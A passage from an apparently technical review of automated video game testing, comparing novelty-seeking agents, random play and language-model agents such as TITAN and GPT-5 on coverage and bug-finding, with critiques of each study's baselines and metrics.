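| CreateYourWorld | 79.52% | 82.73% |
| PokéClicker | 45.79% | 47.99% |

The improvement on CreateYourWorld was statistically significant. Neatest got past the wall in all ten runs with novelty and in seven without it. Two equally good methods would differ by at least that much about one time in five, so the wall result is weak evidence by itself.

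Feldmeier and Fraser chose the two games because they expected novelty to help, so the results don't show how well it would work on a typical game. Just starting a Scratch game can also cover much of its code. The study has no random baseline and doesn't count faults.

The distance measure could also hide some differences between states, because it compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their magnitude. If a state contained only a player's two coordinates, scaled from 0 to 1, the positions (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8) would count as identical. The real lists contain more numbers, which makes such a match less likely.

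### Language models as players

A language model has already learned from its training that keys open doors, which a curiosity-driven agent must discover by trial and error. Mu, Li and colleagues (2026) use this kind of knowledge in *A Large Language Model-Based Framework for Automated Game Quest Testing* to test quests, which are tasks with several stages. The model splits the quest's description into smaller goals and turns these into actions. The tool then records the states it reaches and looks for short routes through them.

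They compared it with random play, a genetic algorithm and a curiosity-driven agent that was based on Gordillo and colleagues' work but also earned rewards for progress in the quest. The table shows what share of the chosen targets, such as reaching a particular state, each method covered in a simple role-playing game.

| Quest | Language model (GPT-5) | Curious agent | Genetic algorithm | Random play |
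|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 stages | 78% | 78% | 78% | 89% |
| 4 stages | 83% | 72% | 67% | 22% |
| 5 stages | 52% | 22% | 15% | 4% |

Random play did best on the short quest but achieved almost nothing on the long one. On the five-stage quest, it had 500 steps, against 560 for GPT-5, 35,000 for the curious agent and about 270,000 for the genetic algorithm. Comparing GPT-5 with random play is therefore roughly fair per step. But choosing a random action costs almost nothing, so random play could have taken far more steps for the same money.

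The targets also lie on the route to completing the quest, so they favour a method that tries to complete it. In Minecraft, GPT-5 visited fewer states than two other language models but covered more of the targets. Mu and colleagues didn't measure how many bugs any method found.

Language models can explore poorly when they have no task. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) asked models to explore three simulated environments freely for up to 100 steps. Qwen3-4B, a small model, reached an average of 28.5% of the checkpoints, but only 18.8% after it was trained to complete tasks. Training a model to pursue goals may therefore make it a worse tester unless something else encourages it to explore.

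*Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduces TITAN, a system for testing large online games. TITAN encourages exploration by using a record of what earlier runs have tried. If an action has repeatedly failed to make progress in a given state, TITAN gives it lower priority than untried actions. When the agent gets stuck, TITAN prompts the model to work out why and to prefer unexplored paths.

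On 20 tasks from two commercial games, TITAN covered 73% of the known states on average. A basic language-model agent covered 60%, and Wuji, which uses reinforcement learning with a reward for new states, covered 55%. In the first game, TITAN found nine bugs and the other two found five each. For the second game, the paper's two bug tables both list six for TITAN but have different counts for the other agents. Wang and colleagues did not include random play in the comparison.

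One bug that TITAN found involved an item that players could use either from a menu or with a button on the screen. Pressing the button froze the game. Wuji always used the menu, so it never triggered the bug. TITAN's record of past attempts may have helped here, but the experiments don't isolate its effect, because Wang and colleagues removed it together with the model's ability to reconsider a failed plan. That change reduced coverage in the first game from 72% to 55%, and the number of bugs found from nine to seven.

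Newer models can test a game without a specially built agent. Maniar and Banatt (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, planted 48 defects in an unpublished role-playing game, which the models couldn't have read about in training. They asked each model to complete quests and report anything wrong. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each found 31 of the planted defects. Astra also found 11 defects that nobody had planted, and Argon found 10. None of Astra's 67 reports was judged a false alarm, compared with about 11% of Argon's 56.

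The models had no novelty reward. Maniar and Banatt suggest varying exploration by giving the agent different personalities. In separate runs, an agent told to be heroic fought the Goblin King, and one told to avoid conflict ended the game through diplomacy. They didn't test whether varying the personality finds more bugs.

They also didn't compare the models with random play. A fair comparison would need to measure reaching a fault separately from recognising it. The planted defects included misleading directions and a quest log that gave away a twist in the story. A random player might come across both, but an oracle that checks only for crashes or players outside the map would miss them.
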